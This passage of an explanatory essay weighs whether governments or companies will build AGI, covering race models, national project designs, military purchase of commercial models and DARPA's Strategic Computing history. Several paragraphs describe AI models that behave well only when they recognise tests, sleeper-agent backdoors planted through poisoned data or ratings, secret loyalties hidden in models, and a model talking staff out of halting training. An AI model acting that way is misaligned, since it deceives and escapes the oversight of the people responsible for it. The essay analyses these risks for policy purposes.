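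| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A race in which no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities is never more dangerous than one in which teams know more, because a team that does not know it is behind has no special reason to take risks. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the most risk. When they know everyone's, the leader takes risks if its nearest rival is close. Which of these two situations is more dangerous depends on how hostile the teams are to each other and how much skill matters, so secrecy about progress is only sometimes safer than openness.

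More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster too. With e and µ both at 1 and all capabilities known, going from two teams to five raises it from 67% to 83%. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team that takes large risks is then less likely to win in a larger field.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates for real countries. Nobody has measured the enmity between the United States and China on this scale. The model leaves out spying and war, and assumes that no team can drop out. It also leaves out enmity above 1, which would mean preferring a disaster to a rival's victory. Excluding that possibility may be too optimistic. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a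 double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

Katzke and Futerman show that a government could reach such a decision rationally. In their example, American officials believe that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if they stop, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. They consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so they accept the smaller risk and go ahead. The only safer choice is to lower the 20% chance, which they cannot do alone.

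### Replies to the argument

One reply is that safety does not always slow a programme down. Researchers began training models on people's ratings of their answers partly to make them safer, and this also made chatbots far more useful. An army also has reason to want a system that follows orders. If precautions improve performance, a state that skips them may fall behind. Armstrong and colleagues allow for something close to this, since a larger µ reduces the benefit of skipping precautions, and they suggest directing research towards methods where that benefit is small.

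This works best for faults that people notice in everyday use, such as misunderstanding orders. But a model that behaves well because it has learned to recognise tests would look just as useful as a trustworthy one, and telling them apart could take months without improving the model's performance. Rendall and colleagues think it is faster and easier to develop AGI without regard for safety. That seems right for hidden faults like this one, even if much ordinary safety work improves a system enough to justify the effort.

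Aschenbrenner replies that the United States should get far enough ahead to be able to slow down. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that a healthy lead would let it "cash in" part of its advantage to work on safety. The race model partly supports him, since a leader can choose total safety if its lead is at least as large as e, the level of enmity. But at maximum enmity, the lead has to be so large that a rival could not catch up even by dropping every precaution.

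A lead that large would be hard to keep. Spies could steal the model, and a rival with no hope of winning has the strongest reason to attack. The doubts about sabotage support Aschenbrenner's argument here, because a large lead is safer to hold if nuclear powers would not dare to bomb one another's data centres. The government would still have to be willing to give up some of its lead by pausing. A president who has promised to win may find it hard to halt a successful project for six months because of an ambiguous test.

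States could also agree not to build superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest alone could lead countries towards a moratorium. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion by treating the situation as a "trust dilemma". In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

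Partial trust is enough. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 50%. The argument therefore depends on both governments believing that a race is very dangerous. A leader who thinks the risk of losing control is tiny may value winning alone above mutual restraint, and for that leader the situation is a prisoner's dilemma.

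The two sides would also need a way to check on each other. Arms control often fails because inspections reveal too much, according to research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that Katzke and Futerman cite. Inspecting all AI would have this problem, since hospitals and armies use the same models. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence alone would be easier to check, because training it would take enormous data centres that satellites can see. They admit this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make widely available hardware sufficient in the long run, so such an agreement might only buy time.

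Such monitoring can be consistent with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because that finding comes from a model in which every team is already racing and learns how capable its rivals are. Inspectors would mainly need to find out whether a rival was racing at all. They could do this by looking at the size and use of its data centres, without seeing how good its algorithms were.

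Rendall and colleagues also propose that governments share better methods of controlling AI with their rivals, a smaller step that would not need a treaty. A government has good reason to do this because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

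## The case that companies are the likelier source

Private companies, not governments, train today's most capable general AI models, known as frontier models. Patrick Sullivan, a US Army lieutenant colonel, predicted around 2017 that superintelligence would also come from a company. Writing in War Room, the online journal of the Army War College, he argued that technology companies could work on a scale no government could match, and that their staff could carry ideas between employers. The AI of the time also improved with use, which favoured firms with huge numbers of customers.

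By contrast, the US government started the atomic bomb project, oversaw it and understood the science behind it, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) claims that private companies will not keep their lead. It describes a separate path to AGI inside national security agencies, which can train systems on decades of secret images and intercepted messages. But it does not show that such systems match commercial ones. Secret data should make a model better at intelligence work, but not necessarily more general. One of the paper's own examples is Grok, which a private company built.

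People who accept that companies are ahead draw opposite conclusions. Some want the government to take over the work because they think a state project would be safer. Others expect the state to buy a dangerous system from a company, along with whatever faults the company left in it.

### The argument for a single project

AI companies have published thresholds at which they would stop training or releasing a model, but a company that stops alone may be overtaken by a competitor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged this in its safety policy by allowing itself to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* argues that a single government project could set one list of thresholds without this worry, because there would be no other American developer to ignore them.

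But merging the American companies would still leave the race with China. The merger would end only the rivalries between firms, which can probably tolerate one another's success. The remaining rivalry would be between hostile governments, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, hostility between competitors makes a race more dangerous.

Supporters also argue that a government could guard the technology better. Anyone who copies a model's weights (the learned numbers inside it) has the model. According to a RAND report cited in *Safety Features*, companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined state without government help. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025), who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, go further and claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. One researcher told them of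 a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". He was one of more than 100 specialists they interviewed, including former intelligence officers and laboratory staff.

In one scenario that some writers consider very possible, an American company comes close to superintelligence and Chinese spies copy what they need. Saboteurs then secretly slow the company down while Chinese firms finish the work. Such theft could also make loss of control more likely, because the thieves might rush more than the original developers or remove the safeguards.

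Moving the same researchers to a government site would not solve the problem. Data centres contain many Chinese components, which a manufacturer could have altered for spying or sabotage, and new supply chains would take years to build. Harris and Harris therefore want a new data centre designed for security from the start. They also want a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use the system unchecked.

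Outsiders cannot check much of this evidence, because many of the interviewees are anonymous and parts of the text are withheld from the published version. The plan's caution also conflicts with its other aims. Harris and Harris accept that superintelligence may prove impossible to control, and they want the project to test its control methods before deciding what to build. But they want to balance that testing against speed, and they would use the project to disrupt similar programmes abroad, which would give rivals a reason to strike back.

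### How a project could stop itself

A government that owned the project could, in principle, simply order it to stop. *Safety Features* explains how this might work in practice. Its author, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, would let even junior technical staff halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. In her example:

1. An engineer who sees a serious danger contacts a designated colleague, who carries out the halt. This colleague stays away from the model while on duty, so that it has no chance to talk them out of it.
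2. Within an hour, the engineer explains the decision to the team that audits safety practices and the team that estimates risks.
3. If the concern seems credible, it goes to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours.
4. The board decides whether to resume training.

The board would also vote at fixed points, such as before training begins, before staff start using a new model and before the model gains access to more systems. Approval would require more than a simple majority. Each time, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the idea of a safety case partly from nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

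She wants Congress to give the board legal power to refuse a training run, and wants civilian technical experts to sit on it as full members. In 1945, a panel of four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but nobody had to follow its advice. Many other scientists on the project disagreed with the panel's support for using the bomb on Japan.

Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes that the project have an emergency reporting channel like CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A separate office would track China's progress and prepare plans in case the weights were stolen. It would be independent of the people building AGI, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify working faster. She would also limit how much AI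 could speed up the research. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours on review to keep up.

A project that followed these rules would probably have to stop for a long time. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a complete safety case for a system much more advanced than those of 2025. She thinks the project should accept the delay, but a government that had set it up to beat China might not. She takes no position on whether to centralise, and warns that a careless or insecure project could do more damage to national security than leaving the work with companies. Congress could also impose most of her measures, including the checkpoints and the binding board, on private firms, so they are almost as good an argument for strict regulation as for a state project.

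### Power, secrecy and China's response

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers arguments for and against centralising Western AGI development in one project. The research group's best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, but the group is very uncertain.

It is mainly about power. When there are several companies, each has experts who can recognise misconduct at another and a reason to expose it. A single project would have fewer outside critics with that knowledge, so somebody inside could more easily give a model secret loyalties to one person or faction while it appeared to serve the government. Losing those outside experts would also make it harder to catch problems in self-directed systems, because they might notice an unintended aim.

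Officials could try to limit the project's power, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Forethought considers such rules less dependable than competition, because a government can reverse a policy, while a company with rivals has to keep customers to survive.

The effect on China is harder to predict. Combining the companies' computers might give the United States a larger lead and so more time to be careful. But China might combine its own laboratories, try harder to steal the model weights or blockade Taiwan. A single project would be a more attractive target, and serious attacks might begin before its defences were ready. Bureaucracy and the lack of competition could also slow the project down.

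Forethought also thinks the alternative, several competing companies, is not that bad. The government could help the companies protect their model weights, and it could regulate the race between them. Companies also sometimes compete on safety, for example by publishing safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

These judgements depend partly on Forethought's view that the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment is below 10%. Someone who thought it was 50% might accept a greater risk of a coup to reduce that chance, but only if they also believed that a single project would be safer. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers another option, in which several governments build AGI together.

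In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, favour a large national programme but object to a secret, military one. They would model the programme on Apollo, which civilians ran in public. They argue that secrecy would make people distrust AI, as many came to distrust nuclear power because they associated it with bombs. A Manhattan Project could also draw the United States into a contest to build power stations and data centres, which China does especially well. Their programme would fund safety research, alternatives to today's language models, and civilian uses such as health care. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also criticises the influence of nuclear analogies on AI policy.

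More people could examine an Apollo-style project, which would partly answer Forethought's concern about scrutiny, but it might also be easier to steal from. Chessen and Martell expect attempts to restrict knowledge about AGI to fail, but they still want to protect the most expensive models from theft. The project could allow scrutiny and reduce the risk of theft by publishing its methods and test results but guarding the weights. Civilian control would not necessarily remove the pressure to hurry, since Apollo was a race against the Soviet Union.

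Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that something as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction should not belong to oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the opposite view. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions an option in between, "golden shares", which would let a government veto a company's decision if it threatened public safety. An opinion column in Townhall, *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), says that the developers who signed the September accord agreed to have outside evaluators inside their laboratories. A classified project might not admit outside evaluators.

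### Buying the danger

A government can end up with a dangerous system without building one. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) describes how armed forces are adapting commercial models. Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer who once worked for OpenAI. She and Sarah Myers West are at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry. Meredith Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal.

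A company first trains a general model on enormous amounts of text and images, many from the internet. Such a model does badly at tasks unlike anything in its training data, so the company and the armed forces train it further on military data for jobs such as sorting intelligence or suggesting targets. The military controls this later training, but most of the model's general ability, and possibly its most serious faults, come from the company's original training.

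Commercial AI models were being used in war by early 2025. In AI Now Institute's *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise* (2025), Khlaaf said Israel's use of them was the first confirmation that commercial models were directly involved in warfare.

A buyer can test how a model behaves but usually cannot find out where that behaviour came from. Military engineers normally require traceability, a record of everything that went into a system and who worked on it. The buyer of a commercial model may not know what was in the training data or who rated the model's answers during training. An enemy could have planted web pages in that data, or given misleading ratings, so that the model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. Researchers call such models "sleeper agents". Tests that do not include the trigger will miss the problem.

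Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that states investigate whether they could build separate military models without commercial parts. The data and workers behind such models would be easier to trace, but the models would still make mistakes, and an enemy who could observe their answers might still extract secrets from them.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers are weakening military testing, which could in theory catch problems the developers missed. Defence engineers traditionally start with a particular use, set a limit on how often the system may fail, and look for evidence that it stays within that limit. At the strictest level of one standard scale, a system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies rely more on general tests, such as puzzles, and on people who try to provoke harmful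 answers. A high score on puzzles is weak evidence of how often a model would mistake a bus for a military truck. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular design against particular requirements.

According to Khlaaf and Myers West, a Pentagon task force on generative AI adopted the companies' approach, and the Pentagon then replaced the task force with an office for rapid experiments. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because companies hide how they develop their models and the armed forces classify how they use them. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf adds that the Pentagon has halved the size of its operational testing office. All of this weakens the argument that an army's demand for reliable equipment would stop it from adopting a dangerous system.

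Khlaaf and her colleagues worry mainly about errors and sabotage, not systems with aims of their own. She and Myers West call existential risks from AI speculative. But the same gaps in inspection would matter if a company's training had accidentally produced a system that pursued the wrong goal and hid this during tests. The armed forces would know even less than the company about where to look.

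The maker's own limits may not last either. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms of service in 2024, as AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money* notes. If a company keeps its limits, the government can choose a more willing supplier. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* counts it as an advantage of Grok that its new owner can supply national security agencies without disputes over usage policies. A model may also be trained to refuse certain requests, but further training for military work can weaken those refusals. Khlaaf thinks the public argument over companies' "red lines" distracts from the more basic problem that the models are too unreliable for choosing targets.

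If she is right, a company's promise to keep people in charge of a weapon does not make the model's advice better. But the purchase argument does not depend on her view of reliability. A more reliable model would be more useful to an army, and officers would have more reason to trust it with important decisions, even though they would still know little about how it came to behave as it does.

### Evidence that would favour each side

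The case for a single project would be stronger if regulation failed to stop American companies from weakening their safeguards to keep up with one another, or if spies stole the weights of a leading model from a company that already had extensive government help with security. Forethought lists both failures among the ways its conclusion could be wrong, along with the possibility that China might be unable to speed up much in response, perhaps because it lacked advanced chips. The case would also be stronger if a government programme abandoned something it badly wanted because an independent safety board refused permission, since the power to pause is untested without such an example.

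The best evidence that purchase is the main route would be the history of each general model in military use, including who trained it first, what the armed forces changed, and which safeguards they removed. The claim would also gain strong support if testers traced a hidden fault in a military system to the company's original training. A model that a government had trained from scratch, and that outperformed the commercial ones, would be strong evidence against it. Such a model would probably be secret, so the lack of public evidence for one does not rule it out.

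## What defence agencies got when they tried to build machine intelligence

The US military's largest attempt to build intelligent machines from the ground up was Strategic Computing, which ran from 1983 to 1993. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the armed forces, ran the programme and spent about $1 billion on it, in addition to its ordinary computer research.

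*Strategic Computing*, a history by Roland and Shiman (2002), concludes that DARPA never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, although it got some remarkable technology. DARPA commissioned the history but stopped funding it before they had finished. Roland and Shiman never had complete access to the agency's files, so they also relied on interviews and on papers that former staff had kept in garages and attics.

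### The 1983 plan

DARPA wanted computers that could cope with events their programmers had not foreseen. *Strategic Computing*, DARPA's 1983 plan for the programme, gives the example of a radar meant to track aircraft automatically. In a then-recent conflict, enemy pilots had approached in groups of four and then turned off in four different directions. The radar kept pointing near the middle of the group until it had lost all of them. The solution was logically simple, but the soldiers operating the radar could not apply it. Programmers far from the front had to write and test new software and send it out by air, which took several days.

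DARPA hoped to avoid such delays with expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a long list of rules. An aircraft's system might contain the rule "if fuel is falling faster than the engines can burn it, suspect a leak". When circumstances changed, people could add or change a rule without rewriting the whole program.

The plan divided the work into four layers, each of which depended on the one before it:

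1. **Microchips** that were faster and used less power.
2. **Computer architectures** in which many processors worked on different parts of a problem at the same time.
3. **AI software** for vision, speech, written language and expert reasoning.
4. **Military applications**, of which there were three at first: a driverless land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders plan battles.

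Two men with different ideas shaped this design. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to improve the lower layers and see what they made possible, because he thought research was too unpredictable for anyone to promise particular products. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would not pay for anything as vague as a "technology base", so he put the three applications at the front of the plan and expected their requirements to drive the research. According to Roland and Shiman, the two never fully reconciled these approaches.

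DARPA's goal for Strategic Computing was less than AGI in the modern sense. It wrote of computers with "human-like" abilities to plan and reason, but it wanted general-purpose parts, such as a vision module, that engineers could combine differently for each job, rather than a single system that could do most intellectual work. People would still set the aims, and DARPA expected intelligent computers to give them more time to define objectives and make judgements. The programme is therefore useful evidence about whether a state agency can build broad abilities, but much weaker evidence about whether a machine with such abilities would develop aims of its own.

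### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The most ambitious application was a reconnaissance vehicle for the army. DARPA planned for it to travel up to 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h. It would plan its own route from a digital map, avoid unexpected obstacles, find its targets and report what it had seen. DARPA estimated that the vision software alone would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, while the most powerful conventional computers of the time could execute 30 to 40 million. The vehicle's computer would also have to fit into a space about the size of a household fridge.

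Clint Kelly, the DARPA manager responsible for the vehicle, asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He thought their answers were too cautious and, as he told Roland and Shiman, added about 20%. The researchers objected, and they and Kelly settled on a schedule that he thought was too easy and they still thought was too hard.

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the vehicle, an eight-ton fibreglass box on eight wheels. A video camera filmed the road ahead. Software searched each image for the edges of the road and calculated a line down the middle, and a separate program steered the vehicle along that line.

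In its first demonstration, near Denver in May 1985, the vehicle drove 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds. That is about 3.5 km/h, slower than most people walk, but DARPA claimed it was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. The vehicle covered 870 metres by sight and the rest by estimating its position from its earlier movements. In the summer of 1987, it crossed open country on a route its software had chosen, driving around gullies, bushes and rocks. That November it reached 20 km/h on a road, averaged 14 km/h, and steered around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h.

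These were real improvements, but the vision software remained unreliable, and its performance changed from day to day with the light. It made errors in autumn, when the low sun made the polished pebbles in the tarmac glitter, and also had trouble with shadows and patches of repaired road. The first road-following program sometimes calculated that the road folded back underneath itself. Its replacement treated the ground as perfectly flat, so it failed on hills. A third program could handle hills but not bends, and a fourth could handle both but was too slow on the vehicle's computers. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who were testing a smaller vehicle in a park, had to mark the edges of the paths with masking tape because their software identified tree trunks as roads.

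The demonstrations made it harder to find a general solution. Martin Marietta had to prepare for a new demonstration every few months, so its engineers chose whatever would work on the test track. One contractor wrote an obstacle-avoidance program that worked only on roads, so the contractor could not test it in a car park. University researchers were supposed to try out riskier ideas on the vehicle, but the engineers rarely had time to help them.

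The day after the successful demonstration in November 1987, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon complained that Martin Marietta was shopping for existing techniques instead of using the new research. DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase. The army, the intended customer, had never asked for a robotic vehicle and did little to save this one. One officer pointed out that something so large, slow and white would be an easy target, which was an unfair criticism of a research vehicle.

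### The Pilot's Associate

DARPA promised an electronic crew member for the air force. It would monitor the aircraft, detect early signs of a fault, revise the mission plan and talk with the pilot over the cockpit noise. It would also learn how a particular pilot liked to fly and share some of what it learned with the systems in other aircraft.

The design combined five expert systems, covering mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics, and communication with the pilot. In 1986 DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft. Both companies added their own money, hoping for an advantage in the competition to build the next fighter.

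Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. According to the Good Science Project, an American organisation concerned with how governments fund research, the system found and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new mission plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot on how to evade an attack, and released flares. However, it needed 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight. The engineers expected much faster computers within a few years, so this was not a serious failure at such an early stage. In a second demonstration, in November 1989, the system worked with less perfect sensor data.

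The air force then tried to make the prototype ready to fly on real missions within three years. By 1991 it was clear that this would not work. One problem was that each expert system followed its own objective, so they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. A tactics system might, for example, recommend a sharp turn when the system monitoring the aircraft advised against it because a wing was damaged. Lockheed's engineers developed a "plan and goal graph", which helped the software infer what the pilot was trying to do and adjust its advice to match. This was a small, early case of misalignment, but the faulty advice came from rules that people had written, and the system showed no sign of forming its own aims.

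The engineers made less progress on some other problems. The software could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where the aircraft involved would end up. Two air force officers who ran the project, Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, wrote in 1991 that their design had often needed technology that did not exist. They still thought the work was useful because it showed researchers what was missing. Some components survived, but according to Roland and Shiman the project ended well short of the robot co-pilot its supporters had imagined.

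### Naval battle management

The navy got the most useful results. DARPA planned a system that would work out what an enemy fleet might be trying to do, propose responses and simulate their likely outcomes. After the commander chose a response, the system would write the orders and later revise its own rules based on what happened. DARPA thought this would take about 20,000 rules, ten times as many as the average expert system had at the time.

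The navy started with a much smaller project, an expert system called FRESH at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor. FRESH kept track of which ships were ready for duty and helped staff decide where to send them. Officers could question it in ordinary English, using a vocabulary of about 5,000 words that included ships' names and naval terms. The developers installed the first version in June 1986, in a room near the operations centre. It received the same live information as the headquarters but could not affect real operations. Experienced officers used it there and told the developers what to change. By 1987 it could do in 90 minutes a job that had taken the staff 15 hours, and the navy used it routinely.

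A related system went to sea on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson in 1986 and showed promise during a six-month tour, although it could not keep up with events in real time. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances, so they had to write the software using invented data and guess what the real data looked like. The navy removed everything secret each time it sent the system back for improvement, so the developers could not see how it was being used.

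The naval programme was supposed to give the fleet headquarters five cooperating expert systems. Roland and Shiman credit it with two that did useful work, and they still count it as a success. They also mention DART, a later program that planned how to load military transport. Some people claim that its contribution to the 1991 Gulf War justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. But DART could not steer a vehicle or advise a pilot. The navy did well because it had a well-defined job for the software and officers who wanted to use it. This is close to the narrow purchasing that sceptics describe today.

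### Why the parts did not combine

DARPA wanted a general-purpose expert system that users could fill with knowledge about any subject, and it hired two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop one. Both improved the tools for building expert systems, but neither produced a general one that DARPA could use in its applications. For each new subject, somebody had to interview specialists and turn their answers into rules. The programs had no common sense to handle situations outside those rules, so engineers called them "brittle". Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led the work at Teknowledge, wrote in 1993 that this technology had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

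Vision was even more disappointing. DARPA had expected faster computers to solve much of the problem, but vision benefited less from them than any other area of AI in the programme. The computers could process the images, but researchers had no dependable way to work out what the images showed. Speech and language software did much better. By 1987 a system at Carnegie Mellon could recognise 1,000 words of continuous speech with 95% accuracy.

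Even the parts that worked were hard to combine. At the end of 1985, the programme had 92 projects at 60 institutions, which used different computers and programming languages. Roland and Shiman compare the task to building a car from parts made for a dozen different models. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, proposed that one contractor in each field should collect and assemble everyone's components. Carnegie Mellon took on this job for computer vision but eventually decided to write its own software, because components that worked in other people's laboratories tended to fail outdoors.

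The schedule made this worse, because DARPA started the applications at the same time as the research they were supposed to use, or earlier. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, received its vision contract in August 1985, three months after the land vehicle's first demonstration. The engineers building the applications therefore bought what was already available. The new parallel computers were not ideal for AI either, because much of the reasoning in AI programs was sequential and hard to divide among thousands of processors.

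DARPA also kept changing how it ran the programme. Kahn, Cooper and most of the other founders had left by the end of 1985, and Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. Budget cuts in 1986 reduced funding for computer architectures from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million within a few months, and some applications never received the parallel computers planned for them. In the late 1980s, DARPA turned towards very fast computers for scientific calculation, where the programme had been more successful. Strategic Computing ended in June 1993 without a public announcement.

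Better management would probably have saved some of this work, but it could not have supplied the method for interpreting images that the land vehicle needed to meet its goals. Roland and Shiman make a similar point by comparing the programme with the Apollo spacecraft. Engineers can plan a very complicated machine if its parts exist or are within reach, but the managers of Strategic Computing had to plan around parts that nobody had invented yet.

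Japan had a similar experience with its Fifth Generation project, which had helped persuade Congress to fund Strategic Computing. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran this civilian programme from 1982 to 1992 and spent roughly $400 million on it. The ministry wanted computers that could reason, converse and translate between languages. Its researchers relied on logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They built working parallel computers for this purpose, but ordinary computers soon became fast and cheap enough to leave little demand for such specialised machines. The project did not achieve its larger goals. Roland and Shiman think it strengthened Japanese computer research but did not help Japan overtake the United States, whose lead in AI grew during those years.

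### Later attempts

In 2004 DARPA tried a different way of getting a driverless vehicle, offering $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry, from Carnegie Mellon, travelled a little over seven miles before getting stuck. DARPA repeated the contest the next year on a 132-mile course and doubled the prize. Five vehicles finished, and the winner, Stanford University's Stanley, took just under seven hours.

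Stanley's software could learn what a drivable surface looked like. Lasers measured the ground in front of the vehicle and found the flat parts. The software then took the colours of those parts from the camera image and looked for similar ground beyond the lasers' range. It repeated this continuously, so it could adjust when the light or the surface changed. Martin Marietta's engineers had struggled with changes like these in the 1980s, when they needed a different program for each kind of road.

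A third contest, the Urban Challenge of 2007, required vehicles to obey traffic rules and share the streets of a disused air base with other cars. Six teams finished, and Carnegie Mellon won. The winning team's leader, William Whittaker, ran the laboratory that had converted a van into a self-driving test vehicle for Strategic Computing. Google later hired Stanford's team leader, Sebastian Thrun, and Chris Urmson, a leading member of the Carnegie Mellon team, for the project that became the robotaxi company Waymo. The military benefited more slowly. Congress had wanted a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015, but the army fell far short of that target.

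DARPA's Personalized Assistant that Learns, which ran from 2003 to 2008, was closer to the old goal of combining many abilities. DARPA wanted one program that could sort an office worker's email, arrange meetings and prepare documents, and get better at these tasks by watching its user. SRI International, a research institute in California, led the largest part of the work, with about 300 researchers from more than 20 institutions. To check that the assistant was learning, evaluators compared it with a version that had its learning switched off.

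In 2007 SRI set up a company to develop a simpler assistant for the public. Apple bought the company in 2010 and put its product, Siri, on the iPhone the following year. Siri could identify the kind of request and pass it to a suitable service, such as one that booked restaurant tables. It left out most of what the DARPA researchers had built, and it learned much less from its users. The programme led to a successful product, but not to the broad, adaptable assistant that DARPA had wanted.

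Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures came the closest of all these efforts to aiming for AGI. DARPA began the programme in 2005 to find designs for a complete artificial mind, combining perception, memory, reasoning and learning and drawing on psychology and neuroscience. In the first phase, several teams worked out designs on paper. DARPA never funded the next phase, in which the teams would have built them, so nobody found out whether any would have worked. Some of the researchers carried on without the programme and later held regular conferences under the same name.

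### Two readings of the record

One reading of this history is that state programmes fail when they aim at general intelligence. The successes had narrower goals, such as crossing a desert or allocating ships. Some of the causes of failure also seem built into government research. An agency has to promise impressive products to get funding, then demonstrate them on schedule. Its managers often leave before the work is finished, and legislators can cut the budget for reasons unrelated to the research. Much in DARPA's past supported JASON's 2017 advice that the Pentagon spend only modestly on AGI.

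These failures don't show that government was the problem, because no company succeeded in the 1980s where DARPA failed. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp were private businesses with commercial customers, and they could not build a general expert system either. DARPA and the Japanese ministry also both relied heavily on rules and facts that people had to write down, so one mistaken choice of method may account for much of what went wrong in both countries. And DARPA takes on projects that it expects to fail. Roland and Shiman suggest a failure rate of perhaps 85%, so any single failure is weak evidence.

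The other reading is that these programmes came too early. A recent smartphone can perform trillions of simple operations per second, well beyond the figure DARPA gave for the land vehicle's vision software, though the operations are not exactly comparable. The vision work showed that computing power was not enough by itself, but researchers now also have neural networks that can recognise a road without anyone describing it in rules. Strategic Computing's managers gave neural networks little attention. Carnegie Mellon used them in a later vehicle, which drove at up to 62 miles per hour (about 100 km/h) on a highway.

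Newer methods have also made it easier to combine different abilities. In the 1980s, DARPA tried and failed to assemble general ability from dozens of incompatible parts. Vision, language and reasoning were separate programs from separate contractors, and engineers had to make them exchange information. Developers today can start with a general model, although connecting it to an aircraft or a command system can still be difficult.

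This second reading explains the technical failures better, but it calls for caution because people made the same argument in 1983. DARPA wrote then that the necessary advances had already happened and only needed combining, and it called progress in expert systems perhaps the most "stunning". Unlike in 1983, general models now exist and anyone can test them. A state that wanted one would no longer have to bet on an untried method, but it would still face changing managers, uncertain budgets and pressure for early results.

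Companies often finished what DARPA had started. Strategic Computing paid for a service that manufactured university researchers' chip designs, and it trained many of the people who later worked in industry. It also supported the first practical computers with thousands of processors. DARPA money did not guarantee a company's success. Thinking Machines, which made one of the best-known of these computers, filed for bankruptcy in 1994, after critics had accused DARPA of favouring it over its competitors. But the driverless cars and Siri both began as military-funded research at a university or research institute, and were then developed further by private companies that had the customers and the money to do so.

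## What building it takes now, and whether states have it

Training a frontier model takes far more money and computing power than DARPA's driverless cars and office assistants did. A state building its own model could copy methods that companies have already tried, but it would still need an enormous number of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity, and people who have done the work before. How much it would need depends on how far today's models are from AGI, and forecasters disagree about that by decades.

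### How developers make a frontier model

Developers begin with a neural network whose weights are random numbers. They give it a piece of text, have it predict the next word, and adjust the weights slightly to make the real next word more likely. They repeat this over trillions of words. To predict well, the network has to pick up grammar, facts and some ability to reason.

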